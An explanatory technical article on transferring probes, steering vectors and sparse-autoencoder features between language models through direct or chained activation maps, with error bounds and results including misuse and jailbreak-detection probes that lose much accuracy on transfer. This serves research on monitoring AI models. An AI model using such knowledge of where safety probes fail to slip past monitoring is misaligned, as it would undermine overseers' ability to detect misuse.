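# Carrying probes, steering vectors and feature detectors between AI models: when a chain of matches is enough and when a direct match is needed

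## The tools, and the maps that carry them between models

A large language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. For each token at each layer, it computes an activation, which is a vector (a list of a few thousand numbers). Work on moving tools between models mostly uses activations from the residual stream. This running sum starts as the token's input embedding, and each layer takes it as input and adds its own output to it.

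Researchers have built several tools on these vectors. Some detect a property, such as whether a prompt asks for help with a cyberattack. Others change the vectors to change what the model does. Every such tool depends on the coordinates of the model it was built on, the source model A, so it will not work unchanged in a different target model C. Carrying it over requires a map, a function learned from examples that turns one model's activations into an estimate of another's. The map can run directly from A to C, or it can pass through an intermediate model B, on the reasoning that if A corresponds to B and B to C, then A should correspond to C. How far that reasoning can be trusted depends partly on what is being carried over, which differs from tool to tool.

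### Three tools

A probe is a simple classifier trained on activations. In the linear case it consists of a direction w, with one weight for each entry of the activation h, and a constant b. Its score is

s = w·h + b

where the dot product w·h multiplies each entry of h by the matching weight and adds up the results. A score above a chosen threshold raises an alarm. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe probes for spotting cyber-offensive prompts. Their simplest version averages w·h over all the tokens of a prompt. Google DeepMind has since put misuse probes into user-facing versions of Gemini. The appeal is cost: the model computes its activations anyway, so the probe adds almost nothing to the bill.

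The most common way to find w is logistic regression on labelled examples. A cruder method subtracts the average activation without the property from the average with it. The result, μ₁ − μ₀, is called the mean-difference direction, and it ignores how widely the activations scatter within each class. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, correct for this scatter to varying degrees with directions proportional to (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀), where Σ is the within-class covariance, I is the identity matrix, and λ controls the strength of the correction. The correction weakens as λ increases, and a very large λ gives the mean-difference direction.

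The usual measure of a probe is AUROC, the probability that a random example with the property scores higher than a random example without it. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling them all or adding a constant doesn't change it. This makes it useful for comparing models whose activations differ in size. It also means that a carried probe with an excellent AUROC may still flag far too many examples, or too few, at its old threshold.

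A steering vector works in the other direction. It changes the activation and lets the rest of the model run on the result:

h′ = h + a·v

Here v is a direction and a is the strength of the push. The mean difference is a common choice for v. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, subtracted the average activation on English tokens from the average on tokens of another language, and used the result to make a model answer in that language. They set the component along v to its typical value for the other language, so a varies from token to token. Sadeghi and Becker instead tie the push to the length of the activation. This makes sense because lengths differ greatly between models. At the layers they used, a residual-stream vector has a length of about 10 in Llama-3.1-8B, about 40 in Qwen3.5-9B and about 40,000 in Gemma-3-12B,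 so a push large enough to overwhelm Llama's activations would be negligible in Gemma.

The third tool, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), is a small network trained to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each dictionary entry is a feature. Feature i has an encoder direction e_i and a decoder direction d_i, and the network computes

f_i = σ(e_i·h + b_i), and then h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + b

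The function σ sets all but the strongest values to zero, so only a handful of features are active on any token. The dictionary has many more entries than the activation has numbers. Chen and colleagues trained dictionaries of up to 32,768 entries on the small model Pythia-160m, whose activations have 768 numbers. The encoder direction detects the feature, and f_i can serve as a detector's score. The decoder direction is what the feature adds to the activation when it is active. A feature therefore contains something like a probe and something like a steering vector, and the two directions can differ.

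### Why a tool does not fit another model

The most obvious obstacle to moving a tool between models is that their activations can differ in width. In *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, Alpman and Altun (2026) worked with six models whose activations have 2,560, 3,840 or 4,096 entries. A probe with 2,560 weights can't be applied directly to an activation with 4,096 entries, because a dot product requires vectors of equal length.

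Two of the six models share a width of 2,560 and three share 4,096, but equal width does not help much. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) points out that residual streams of equal width can still use different bases. If you rotated every residual-stream vector in a network, and rotated all the weights that read from the stream or write to it to match, the network's output would be exactly the same, leaving aside some complications from normalisation layers. Training on text therefore does not strongly favour one orientation over another, and there is no reason to expect two models that start from different random weights to end up with the same one. Entry 17 in one model's residual stream has nothing to do with entry 17 in the other's, so a copied probe would run without an error but return meaningless numbers.

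The third difference is depth. The models Alpman and Altun use have between 32 and 48 layers, so layer 20 is a different stage of the computation in each. To account for this, they take the layer 60% of the way through each model. Chen and colleagues look for the layer in the second model whose activations correlate best with those of the chosen layer in the first. Bakker and Louizos join the activations of all layers into one long vector, so they don't have to choose a layer.

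### Fitting a map on anchor texts

To fit a map, researchers run the same texts, called anchor texts, through both models and store the two activations for each text as a pair. Anchor texts need no labels and need not concern the property that the tool detects. Alpman and Altun used 600 sentences from a reading-comprehension dataset as their standard set. Sadeghi and Becker used 12,800 texts made from Wikipedia sentences. *PRISM* (2026), a study of interventions on models that call software tools, fitted its maps on benign inputs only.

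A linear map with an offset then predicts the activation of C from that of A:

h_C ≈ M_AC h_A + b_AC

The order of the letters gives the direction of travel, so M_AC goes from A to C and M_CA goes from C back to A. The ridge map is the M and b that minimise

Σ ‖h_C − M h_A − b‖² + α‖M‖²

where the sum runs over the anchor texts. The first term is the squared error. The second is a penalty on large weights, and its strength α comes from testing on texts held back from the fit. Some such restraint is necessary because the matrix is so big. *Five Architectures, One Shared Space Cross-Model Representational Alignment Without Weight Merging* (2026) counts up to 2,048 × 2,048 free parameters in each of its maps, about four million numbers, estimated from 128 texts. *PRISM* reduces the load by first compressing each model's activations to their main directions of variation, and fits the ridge map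 between those.

The penalty shrinks the map's weights most for directions in which A's anchor activations vary little. If the activations have a total squared spread of s² along a direction, the penalty multiplies the fitted weights for that direction by s²/(s² + α). The map therefore keeps 90% of the weight when s² is nine times α, and 10% when s² is a ninth of α. With 20,000 anchor sentences, Alpman and Altun measured a factor of about 0.88 in the quarter of directions with the most variation and about 0.12 in the quarter with the least. If a tool relies on a direction in which neutral text hardly varies, the ridge map weakens that part of the tool more than the rest, which changes the direction the tool points in.

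The orthogonal Procrustes map rules this out by allowing only rotations and reflections. After subtracting each model's mean activation, it minimises

Σ ‖h_C − Q h_A‖², subject to QᵀQ = I

where ᵀ marks the transpose, the matrix with its rows and columns exchanged. The solution is in closed form. Form the sum of the products h_C h_Aᵀ over the anchors, decompose it as U S Vᵀ (the singular value decomposition), and set Q = UVᵀ. This keeps the information about which axis of A goes with which axis of C and throws away S, which holds the strengths. The result preserves lengths and angles. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) fits such a rotation on 3,000 pictures of neutral faces, shown to models that take images as well as text, and then uses it to carry directions for six emotions that played no part in the fit.

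If the two models differ in width, Q can be a rotation only between subspaces, and if the source is wider, some of its directions are lost entirely. Using too few anchors has a similar effect. Alpman and Altun build their map from 600 centred activations, which span at most 599 dimensions, and the map preserves lengths and angles only inside that span.

A freely fitted linear map can always match or beat a rotation on the anchors, since every rotation is a linear map. Only testing the tools after transfer can show whether it also carries them better.

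### Two rules for carrying a direction

Steering vectors and probes must be carried between models with different matrices whenever the map stretches some directions more than others, even though both are lists of numbers with the same length as an activation.

A steering vector is a displacement. If the activation in A moves from h_A to h_A + v_A, the mapped activation in C moves by M_AC v_A, because the offset b_AC is there before and after and cancels. This gives the steering rule:

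v_C = M_AC v_A

A probe is a recipe for turning an activation into a score, and the activations it will meet now come from C. To apply the old recipe, first translate the activation of C back into the coordinates of A, then score it:

w_A·h_A ≈ w_A·(M_CA h_C + b_CA) = (M_CAᵀ w_A)·h_C + constant

So the probe rule uses the transpose of the reverse map:

w_C = M_CAᵀ w_A

The constant shifts every score equally. It leaves AUROC alone but matters for a threshold.

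The probe rule and the steering rule can give different results for the same vector. Suppose activations have only two entries, and C stores the same two quantities as A, but with the first doubled and the second halved. Then M_AC turns (x, y) into (2x, y/2), and M_CA turns (x, y) into (x/2, 2y). Let the probe in A be w_A = (1, 1), which adds the two entries. The probe rule gives w_C = (0.5, 2). Applying the steering rule to the probe by mistake would give (2, 0.5).

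| Text | Activation in A | Score in A | Activation in C | Score in C, probe rule | Score in C, steering rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | (3, 1) | 4 | (6, 0.5) | 4 | 12.25 |
| Second | (1, 4) | 5 | (2, 2) | 5 | 5 |

For a probe, the probe rule reproduces both scores, but the steering rule reverses their order, which changing the threshold can't fix. For a steering vector, the steering rule is the correct one. It converts a push of (1, 1) in A to the equivalent push of (2, 0.5) in C. The probe rule would instead push C by (0.5, 2), which is equivalent to pushing A by (0.25, 4). That is a quarter of the intended push on the first quantity and four times the intended push on the second.

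The probe and steering rules agree when the map is a rotation Q, because the inverse of a rotation is its transpose. The probe rule then gives (Qᵀ)ᵀ w_A = Q w_A, the same as the steering rule. For example, a quarter turn takes (x, y) to (−y, x). The first text's activation becomes (−1, 3) and the probe becomes (−1, 1), so the score is still 1 + 3 = 4.

In the example, M_CA undoes M_AC exactly, but real maps are less exact. Sadeghi and Becker fit the two directions separately, so the reverse map is not the inverse of the forward one. Between models of different widths, no such inverse exists. Chen and colleagues instead train both maps together, with a penalty when mapping an activation to the other model and back doesn't recover the original.

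Transferring a sparse autoencoder feature requires both rules. Chen and colleagues derive this by writing out the steps of mapping an activation of the new model back to the old one, running the old autoencoder, and mapping the result forward again. The reverse map transfers the encoder direction, and the forward map transfers the decoder direction. The offsets matter here too, because they are part of the threshold that determines whether the feature is active.

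How much does the wrong rule cost in practice? To express that, one needs to compare a carried detector with some reference detector, and the natural measure is retention, the share of the reference's above-chance AUROC that the carried detector keeps:

retention = (AUROC of the carried detector − 0.5) / (AUROC of the reference − 0.5)

If the native probe, built on the target model itself, has an AUROC of 0.95 and the carried probe has 0.85, retention is (0.85 − 0.5)/(0.95 − 0.5), or 78%. A carried probe at chance has zero retention, and one that ranks examples backwards has negative retention.

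Sadeghi and Becker carried probes for truthfulness and sentiment between Llama, Qwen and Gemma, in all six directions. Under the probe rule, retention relative to the native probe was 81–91%. Under the steering rule the probes carried into Gemma collapsed, to between −10% and 17%. In the other eight cases the wrong rule still gave 62–87%, and that is perhaps the more worrying result, since someone who tried only those pairs could take the mistake for an ordinary loss in transfer. Steering vectors failed in a matching way. Gemma's mean-difference directions, carried into the other two models by the steering rule, had 62–81% of the effect of the native ones; carried by the probe rule they had between −13% and 7%. (Even under the right rules, steering vectors mostly lost more than probes did.)

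Retention overstates how well a probe carries over when the native probe is close to perfect. Sadeghi and Becker calculate that at a native AUROC of 0.96–0.98, a carried probe can lose a third of the separation between the two classes, measured in units of their spread, and still have a retention of about 85%.

### Chains and shared spaces

A direct map is one fitted on paired activations of A and C themselves. A chained map comes from applying an A-to-B map and then a B-to-C map, with no text ever run through both A and C. For a steering vector this means

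v_C = M_BC M_AB v_A

For a probe, apply the probe rule twice. The first step gives a probe on B, M_BAᵀ w_A, and the second carries that on to C:

w_C = M_CBᵀ M_BAᵀ w_A

Carrying a steering vector from model A through B to C uses the A-to-B and B-to-C maps, while carrying a probe uses the C-to-B and B-to-A maps. A sparse autoencoder feature needs all four. If steering vectors still work after being carried from A through B to C, that is evidence about only two of the four maps, and little evidence about whether a probe would work. Rotations are again the exception when all the reverse maps are transposes of the forward ones, because both formulas then reduce to the same product.

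Chains also make it important to say which reference a retention figure uses. Suppose the native probe on C has an AUROC of 0.90, a probe carried by the direct map has 0.74, and one carried by the chain has 0.73. Counting only AUROC above the chance level of 0.5, the chain retains 96% relative to the direct map and under 58% relative to the native probe. The first figure measures how much is lost by using the chain instead of the direct map, and the second measures how well the carried probe works compared with the native one. Alpman and Altun report retention relative to native probes for most of their experiments but relative to the direct map for their chains, so the two sets of percentages can't be compared directly.

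A shared space is a common coordinate system into which every model has its own map. Carrying a tool from A to C this way also takes two steps, but the tool passes through the shared space instead of another model's activations. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* aligns three models at once in a consensus frame that favours none of them, then adds a fourth, Gemma-3, with its own map. Bakker and Louizos build a shared space without fitting any map, by describing each activation by its angular distances to a fixed set of anchor texts.

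### Why anyone would take the detour

Alpman and Altun say that training a new probe on the target model takes few resources and is usually preferable to transferring one if the original labelled texts are still available. They reserve transfer for cases where the texts have been deleted, cannot cross a privacy or compliance boundary, or belong to an outside vendor. Bakker and Louizos add that a developer may have restricted access to the models as well as the data.

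None of this yet calls for an intermediate model. If A and C can both run the same few hundred harmless sentences, a direct map is easy to fit. Going through B is justified only by a further obstacle, and the clearest is a lack of common anchor texts. A and B may have been matched on one set of texts, and B and C on another. Alpman and Altun imitate this situation by fitting the two halves of their chains on separate pools of 600 sentences. *Are All Models Multimodal?* (2026) offers a more striking case. It uses speech recordings to train an adapter that connects a speech encoder to one language model, then adds a linear bridge from that model's input embeddings to those of a second, which has had no training on audio. No training example needs to span the whole route from the speech encoder to the second language model.

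Retiring the source model A also makes a direct match harder, because nobody can run new texts through it. But if someone saved a set of anchor texts and A's activations on them, running C on those texts is enough to build a direct map. The chain through B is the only option when only A's tools and its finished maps to and from B are left. Private data can create the same situation. For example, a hospital that matched A and B on patient records might release the maps but not the records.

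The last reason is the number of models. Since probes and steering vectors need maps in opposite directions, n models need n(n − 1) direct maps. *Five Architectures, One Shared Space Cross-Model Representational Alignment Without Weight Merging* fits all 20 for its five models. Thirty models would need 870. Routing all transfers through one hub model takes 2(n − 1) maps, which is 8 for five models and 58 for thirty. But as the same paper notes, fitting every model onto one fixed target makes that target a privileged reference. Whatever the hub represents poorly is then lost in every transfer that passes through it. Much of the reason for using a shared space is to avoid this dependence on a single model.

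### Two meanings of "direct"

People who say that a tool needs "a direct match" with the target model may mean either a direct map, fitted on A and C together, or direct validation, which is testing the carried tool on C with labels or behaviour from C. The two are independent, so a chained probe can be tested thoroughly on C, and a directly mapped probe can be used without any test.

A map's accuracy in predicting held-out activations is no substitute for testing the carried tool on labelled examples run through the target model. Sadeghi and Becker used only direct maps. On neutral text of the kind used for fitting, the maps explained 48–70% of the variance in the target's activations. On the texts about truthfulness and sentiment, where the probes had to work, they explained 13–47%. Yet the carried probes kept more than four fifths of the native probes' above-chance AUROC, which neither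 range would have predicted. In a chain, testing the tool on the intermediate model is not enough either, because that checks only the first map.

A direct map requires some unlabelled text, access to C, and either access to A or stored activations from it. Direct validation doesn't require access to A, but it needs labelled examples for C, which were often missing when someone decided to carry the tool over.

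## When two good matches guarantee a third

The argument for carrying a tool from A to C through B treats matches between models as if they were equalities. They are only approximate, so the argument needs some premises to hold it up. Five of them together would justify using the carried tool:

1. Each map preserves the direction that the tool uses.
2. The errors of the two maps do not add up to a failure.
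3. The tool keeps its function: a probe still reads the property, and a steering vector still changes it.
4. The label means the same thing in the target model as in the source.
5. The threshold of the probe, or the strength of the steering push, still fits.

A chain of matches can fail on function, labels, thresholds, directions or errors while the other four hold. The first three depend on what each model does with its activations, so only experiments can settle them. Directions and errors are geometric, so simple algebra can settle much about them.

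### Chains without error

Suppose that h_B = Q₁h_A and h_C = Q₂h_B for every activation, where Q₁ and Q₂ are rotations of the full space. Then h_C = Q₂Q₁h_A. The product of two rotations is a rotation, so the chain preserves every length and angle. A direct fit on enough texts run through A and C would find the same map, so going through B adds no error.

Invertible linear maps compose just as well. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) proves that such a map exists between the final activations of two models that give the same output scores on every input. Each model must compute its scores by multiplying its final activation by a matrix, and the activations and matrices must use all the available dimensions. Under these conditions there is exactly one linear map between the two models. With three such models, chaining the map from the first to the second with the map from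 the second to the third therefore gives the direct map from the first to the third. The paper also proves an approximate version, in which small differences in the scores allow small errors in the map, though the errors can be larger along directions that barely affect the scores. The theorem covers only the final layer, but most probes and steering vectors are used at earlier layers, and different models in real use do not give identical scores.

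Multiplying two best-fitting rotations always gives a rotation, even if the fits were poor, so a chained map can preserve every length and angle and still send a vector in the wrong direction. In favourable cases, though, chaining is accurate. *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning* (2026) fits length-preserving maps between models that embed pictures and text together, and finds that the chained maps almost match the direct ones for every triplet of models it tests.

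### What two correlations guarantee

How close do two approximate matches have to be? Follow one probe along the chain. For a given text, let a be the score of the original probe on A, b the score on B after one transfer, and c the score on C after two. Over some population of texts, a and b have correlation r₁, and b and c have correlation r₂. Rescale all three scores to mean 0 and variance 1. Then a and c each split into a part that b predicts and a remainder uncorrelated with b:

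a = r₁b + √(1 − r₁²)·u

c = r₂b + √(1 − r₂²)·w

The remainders u and w also have variance 1. Multiplying the two lines and averaging over texts gives

corr(a, c) = r₁r₂ + √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²))·corr(u, w)

Nothing about r₁ and r₂ restricts corr(u, w), which can lie anywhere from −1 to 1. The guarantee is the worst case:

corr(A, C) ≥ r₁r₂ − √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²))

| Correlation of each link | Guaranteed for A and C | Expected if the remainders are unrelated |
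|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| 0.9 | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| 0.8 | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| 0.7 | nothing (−0.02) | 0.49 |

The guaranteed correlation is above zero only if r₁² + r₂² is greater than 1. A correlation is the cosine of an angle, so a correlation of 0.9 corresponds to an angle of about 26 degrees. In the worst case the angles add, so three links of 0.9 guarantee a correlation of only 0.22, and four don't guarantee a positive correlation.

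The worst case can arise with ordinary features. Suppose the probe on B responds to how harmful a request is, the probe on A to harmfulness plus length, and the probe on C to harmfulness minus length. If harmfulness and length are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the probes on A and C each correlate with the one on B at 0.71, but their correlation with each other is zero.

People who expect matches to weaken gradually along a chain usually assume that the correlation between A and C is the product r₁r₂. This is correct when the remainders are unrelated, as they would be if each map added its own random noise. The product is too low when the remainders are positively correlated. This can happen if A and C come from one family of models and B from another, because A and C may share features that B lacks. A and C can agree perfectly even when both links are 0.7.

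The bound applies only when all the correlations describe the same population of texts. They need not come from the same sample, so measuring r₁ on one random batch of encyclopedia sentences and r₂ on another is fine, apart from sampling error. But if r₁ comes from encyclopedia sentences and r₂ from computer code, the bound guarantees nothing about the correlation between a and c. This requirement makes the bound less useful, because a lack of common texts is the best reason for building a chain, and anyone who can run the same texts through all three models could measure the correlation between a and c directly.

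### Pairings are worse behaved than maps

Some matches pair a feature of A with a feature of B. Features split and merge between dictionaries, so even a single pairing is doubtful. A common rule is to accept a pair whose similarity exceeds a threshold, but this rule is not transitive. With a threshold of 0.8, both links of a chain can pass while the features at its two ends have a similarity of 0.28.

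Pairing each feature with its nearest neighbour creates a different problem, because a chain of close matches can miss the closest direct match. Suppose the features are directions in a plane. A has a feature at 0°, the nearest feature in B is at 20°, and C has features at 45° and −30°. A's feature has a cosine of 0.94 with B's, and B's has a cosine of 0.91 with its nearest feature in C, the one at 45°. The chain therefore pairs A's feature with the one at 45°, where the cosine is only 0.71, although the feature at −30° is closer to A's, with a cosine of 0.87.

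Requiring a one-to-one assignment doesn't help either. For example, models A, B and C could each have four features at right angles, like the points of a compass, with B's compass turned 30° clockwise from A's and C's turned 30° clockwise from B's. The best assignment from A to B pairs each feature with the one 30° clockwise from it. The same is true from B to C, and from C back to A, because a compass turned by 90° has its points in the same positions. Every matched pair has a cosine of 0.87, but following the matches from A through B and C back to A leads from north to east. The chain from A to C pairs features 60° apart, while the best direct assignment pairs features 30° apart.

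*Model Merging* (2026) reports this behaviour for real networks. To combine the weights of several networks, it first reorders their neurons so that similar ones line up. When the orderings are computed separately for each pair of networks, applying them in turn around a loop generally does not return every neuron to its original position. Even with two networks, the best ordering from A to B need not be the reverse of the best one from B to A. *Multi-Way Representation Alignment* (2026) raises the same objection to maps between activations that are fitted separately for each pair. Both papers instead fit all the models to a common reference, so that every route between two models gives the same result.

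However, a consistent set of matches may contain a worse match than any in an inconsistent set. In the compass example, north comes back as north only if at least one of the three links pairs features 60° apart.

### How errors pass through a chain

Write e₁ for the error of the first map and e₂ for the error of the second map on genuine activations of B:

M_AB h_A + b_AB = h_B + e₁

M_BC h_B + b_BC = h_C + e₂

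Now feed the output of the first map into the second:

M_BC(h_B + e₁) + b_BC = h_C + M_BC e₁ + e₂

The chained error is the first error passed through the second map, plus the second error. Its length depends on the directions of these two terms. If the second map, M_BC, is a rotation and the errors have lengths 3 and 4, the chained error has length 7 when the terms point in the same direction, 5 when they are at right angles, and 1 when they point in opposite directions. Unrelated errors in thousands of dimensions are usually close to right angles, but systematic errors may not be.

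*On the Spectral Geometry of Cross-Modal Representations* (2026) instead claims that a chain's error is at most the product of its links' errors. But the product of two errors below 1 is smaller than either, so this bound would make the chain better than its links. The fractions that survive each map multiply, as in r₁r₂, while the errors add. The paper's experiment chains a map from an image model to a text model with a map from that text model to another, each fitted on just 20 pairs. The chain finds the right text for 0.3% of images, compared with 1.3% for a direct map and 0.1% for guessing. This is a poor guide to chains of good maps, since even the direct map rarely finds the right text.

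A probe depends on the reverse maps instead. Write e_CB and e_BA for their errors. The error in the score is then

w_A·(M_BA e_CB + e_BA)

The dot product keeps only the part of the error that lies along w_A, so even a small error in that direction can ruin the probe. Errors at right angles to w_A don't change the score, however large they are. The overall accuracy of a map is averaged over thousands of dimensions, so it is weak evidence for the first premise.

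Steering vectors also tolerate errors that stay the same before and after a change, because the vectors are differences between activations and such errors cancel. *When Do Composition Errors Change Decisions?* (Serval, 2026) reports this effect in maps between vision models. The experiment moved, turned or enlarged an object in a picture and checked whether a map between two models carried the resulting change in activation. On pictures of textured shapes, the map's squared error on the activations themselves was 0.85 to 11.5 times the squared size of the change, but the map still explained 17–82% of the change's variance.

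The formula for the chained error also assumes that e₂ is the second map's error on the activations it will actually receive, but researchers normally know only its error on its own anchor texts. Serval measured how much these two errors can differ, using chains of actions inside one vision model. For each action, Serval fitted a map from a picture's activation before the action to its activation afterward. Multiplying two such maps in both orders gives a prediction of how much the order of the actions matters. The prediction is scored on a scale where 1 is exact and 0 is the score for predicting that order makes no difference.

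In all 24 comparisons, the chained maps did worse than one map fitted directly to the effect of the order. Serval points out that this is expected, because the direct map is trained to predict that effect. But the gap can be large, as with enlarging and shifting photographs, where the direct map scored 0.83 and the chain −0.43 on activations from the model DINOv2. Small samples do not explain this gap, since the two methods agreed to within 0.02 on artificial data of the same size in which the actions had exactly linear effects.

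Much of the trouble came from the training pictures. Serval had fitted each map on untouched pictures, but the second map in a chain has to work on pictures that the first action has already altered. Refitting the maps on an even mix of untouched and altered pictures raised the chain's score from −0.43 to 0.65. A similar problem could arise in a chain of models if the B-to-C map were fitted on encyclopedia sentences and later had to carry activations from deceptive replies.

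### Good links, bad chain

Some chains fail even though both maps look accurate on their own anchor texts.

A chain fails most plainly when the intermediate model lacks the concept. Suppose that A and C both distinguish sincere praise from sarcastic praise, while B computes the same activation for both. No map from B to C can recover the distinction, however flexible it is, because any function of B's activation gives the same result for both kinds of praise. A direct map from A to C would avoid this problem. The accuracy of the maps won't reveal the failure, because sarcasm accounts for very little of the variation in ordinary text. In practice, B may represent something correlated with sarcasm, such as exclamation marks. The chained probe would then detect exclamation marks instead, and might still pass a casual test.

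A map can create such a gap by itself if it first compresses the activations to their main directions of variation. Lee and Kondor showed this with artificial data. They hid eight shared dimensions in spaces of 64 and 128 dimensions, trained probes on the first space and carried them to the second. With no irrelevant variation, compressing to the main directions gave an accuracy of 0.996, where 0.5 is chance. When they added 56 irrelevant dimensions to each space, accuracy fell to 0.573. Compressing to the directions the probes use instead still gave 0.991.

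A chain can also fail when the anchor texts for its two maps span different subspaces of B. For example, the A-to-B texts might vary only along B's first and second axes, and the B-to-C texts only along its second and third. Each map can be perfect on its own texts, but the chain carries only the second axis. The A-to-B map produces nothing along the third axis, and the B-to-C map wasn't fitted to any variation along the first, so a tool that the A-to-B map places along the first axis is lost before it reaches C.

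With a realistic number of anchors, each span covers only a small part of B. Alpman and Altun's 600 anchors span at most 599 dimensions. They estimate that, in a single map, the limited span lowers the achievable alignment between the carried and native directions by 10.5% for harmful requests and 30.4% for hard mathematics problems. If the two spans in a 4,096-dimensional intermediate model were unrelated, projecting a vector from one onto the other would keep only about 15% of its squared length. Real spans overlap far more when the texts are of the same kind. Alpman and Altun drew both sets of anchors from one dataset, and most of their chains lost little. They did not test chains whose two halves used different kinds of text.

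The last case is ridge shrinkage, which multiplies. One hop through Alpman and Altun's ridge maps keeps a factor of 0.879 in the strongest quarter of directions and 0.123 in the weakest. If the directions line up, so that weak directions in one model map to weak directions in the next, two hops leave 0.879² = 0.77 and 0.123² = 0.015. (This is arithmetic, not a measurement, since Alpman and Altun chained rotations rather than ridge maps.)

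Because the parts of a tool shrink unequally, its direction turns further with each hop. Take a tool direction with a small component of 0.1 along a strong direction and 0.995 along a weak one:

| | Strong component | Weak component | Cosine with the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.100 | 0.995 | 1.00 |
| After one hop | 0.088 | 0.122 | 0.87 |
| After two hops | 0.077 | 0.015 | 0.29 |

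After one hop the tool still points roughly the right way. After two it points mostly along the strong direction, which was originally a minor part of it. The cosine between the one-hop and two-hop directions is 0.73, so the product rule, which assumes unrelated errors, gives 0.87 × 0.73 = 0.63 for the chain. The actual figure is 0.29, the lowest the correlation bound allows, because both hops turn the tool towards the strong direction and their angles add in full. The product rule is therefore unreliable for shrinkage, which is a systematic error.

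### Longer chains

With more than two maps, the error of each one passes through all the maps after it. Sun (2026), in *Transformation Laws in Neural Representations*, proves an accumulation law for a related problem: repeating one transformation, such as a small change of hue, on the activations of a single vision network. It is not a theorem about chains of different models. Let the true transformation stretch distances by at most a factor L, and let the fitted map miss by at most ε in one step. The error after n steps then satisfies

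E_n ≤ ε + L·E_{n−1}

The proof uses an intermediate point, obtained by applying the true transformation to the previous prediction. The new prediction differs from this point by at most ε, the error added at this step. The intermediate point differs from the truth by at most L times the previous error. Repeating the argument gives the totals below for ε = 0.1.

| True transformation | L | Bound after 2 steps | Bound after 8 steps | Growth |
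|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contracting | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.20 | levels off at ε/(1 − L) |
| Length-preserving | 1 | 0.20 | 0.80 | linear, nε |
| Expanding | 2 | 0.30 | 25.5 | exponential |

The same steps work for two different maps between models and give a limit of ε₂ + L₂ε₁, where L₂ is the largest stretch of the second map. The three cases differ little at two hops. Expansion is mainly a danger in long chains, and Sun did not test an expanding case.

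The law also requires ε to hold at every state the chain visits. Sun split a fixed amount of blurring into more and more steps and scored the results on a scale where 0 is no better than doing nothing and 1 matches a truly blurred picture. One version of the fitted maps scored 0.76 in one step, 0.68 in two, 0.63 in four and 0.48 in eight. Sun attributes the decline to growth in ε as the chain drifted into states where the fitted maps were worse. Blurring makes pictures more alike, but that does not prove that this is the contracting case, in which errors level off, because Sun also found that blurring slightly stretched typical distances in the response of the classifier reading the activations.

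Some long chains do work. Serval fitted a map in the language model SmolLM3 that moves the answer to a calendar question forward by one day. Applying the map seven times should return the answer to the original day, and it did on 83–90% of prompts.

A map that multiplied every activation by 0.01 would shrink its errors and the signal by the same factor, leaving the detector's AUROC unchanged. This law is therefore not a reason to seek out contracting maps for a detector.

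### When an error changes a decision

If a probe raises an alarm for scores above zero, an error that lowers a score from 3.1 to 2.6 doesn't change the decision, but the same error reverses it for a text that scored 0.2. A chain of matches must therefore keep the number of texts that cross zero small.

In a test of Serval's maps, a program had to choose the better order for enlarging and shifting an object. With the original chains, it chose wrongly in 24–30% of cases, depending on the vision model. Fitting the maps on mixed pictures cut this to 3–7%. Fitting a separate map for each step then clearly improved the accuracy of the predicted activations again. The program still chose wrongly in 4–8% of cases, because the activation errors left after the mixed-picture fit were no longer affecting its choice.

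Lee and Kondor turn this idea into a bound for carrying probes with a single map. They start from a bank of several probes on the source model. Directions that no probe in the bank reads have no effect on any score, so the method discards them and aligns only the rest. Let δ be the average disagreement between the two models' scores, after the best linear recombination of the target's scores. (All averages here are root mean squares over a population of texts.) For a probe whose weights in the reduced space have length ‖a‖, the average error E in the carried score satisfies

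E ≤ ‖a‖·δ/σ

Here σ is the smallest non-zero singular value of the matrix whose rows are the bank's probes. It measures how distinct the probes are. For two probes of length 1 at right angles, σ is 1. If they are 10° apart, σ is 0.12 and the bound is eight times looser. This is because recovering the second dimension depends on the small difference between two nearly equal scores. A near-duplicate probe therefore adds little to a bank and can make its alignment less stable.

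The next step is from errors to decisions. Choose a margin γ around the boundary. If the carried probe decides differently from the original, then either the original score was within γ of the boundary, or the error was at least γ. This gives

P(decision changes) ≤ P(|original score| ≤ γ) + (E/γ)²

Suppose that 3% of texts score within 0.5 of the boundary and the average error is 0.1. Then at most 3% + 4% = 7% of decisions change. In a chain of two maps that each contribute an error of 0.1 to the score, the errors can add up to 0.2. The limit then rises to 3% + 16% = 19%, because doubling the error quadruples the second term. The bound covers only agreement with the original probe, so it can hold even if that probe was wrong or the label means something different in the target model.

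To see how much real probes lose when moved between models, Lee and Kondor trained eleven probes on Qwen-2.5-7B and carried them to Mistral-7B, a model from another developer. They fitted the map on unlabelled texts, then tested the probes on Mistral with labelled examples. As a control, they carried the same probes to a model with random weights.

| Property | AUROC on Qwen (source) | AUROC on Mistral | AUROC on random weights |
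|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.975 | 0.972 | 0.511 |
| Toxicity | 0.976 | 0.926 | 0.580 |
| Moderation | 0.890 | 0.820 | 0.512 |
| Harmful content | 0.791 | 0.773 | 0.632 |
| Jailbreaking | 0.974 | 0.669 | 0.522 |

Relative to the original probe on Qwen, retention is 99% for sentiment and 36% for jailbreaking (attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules). Both figures come from the same bank and pair of models, so one probe transferring well is little evidence that another will. The first premise therefore has to hold for each tool separately.

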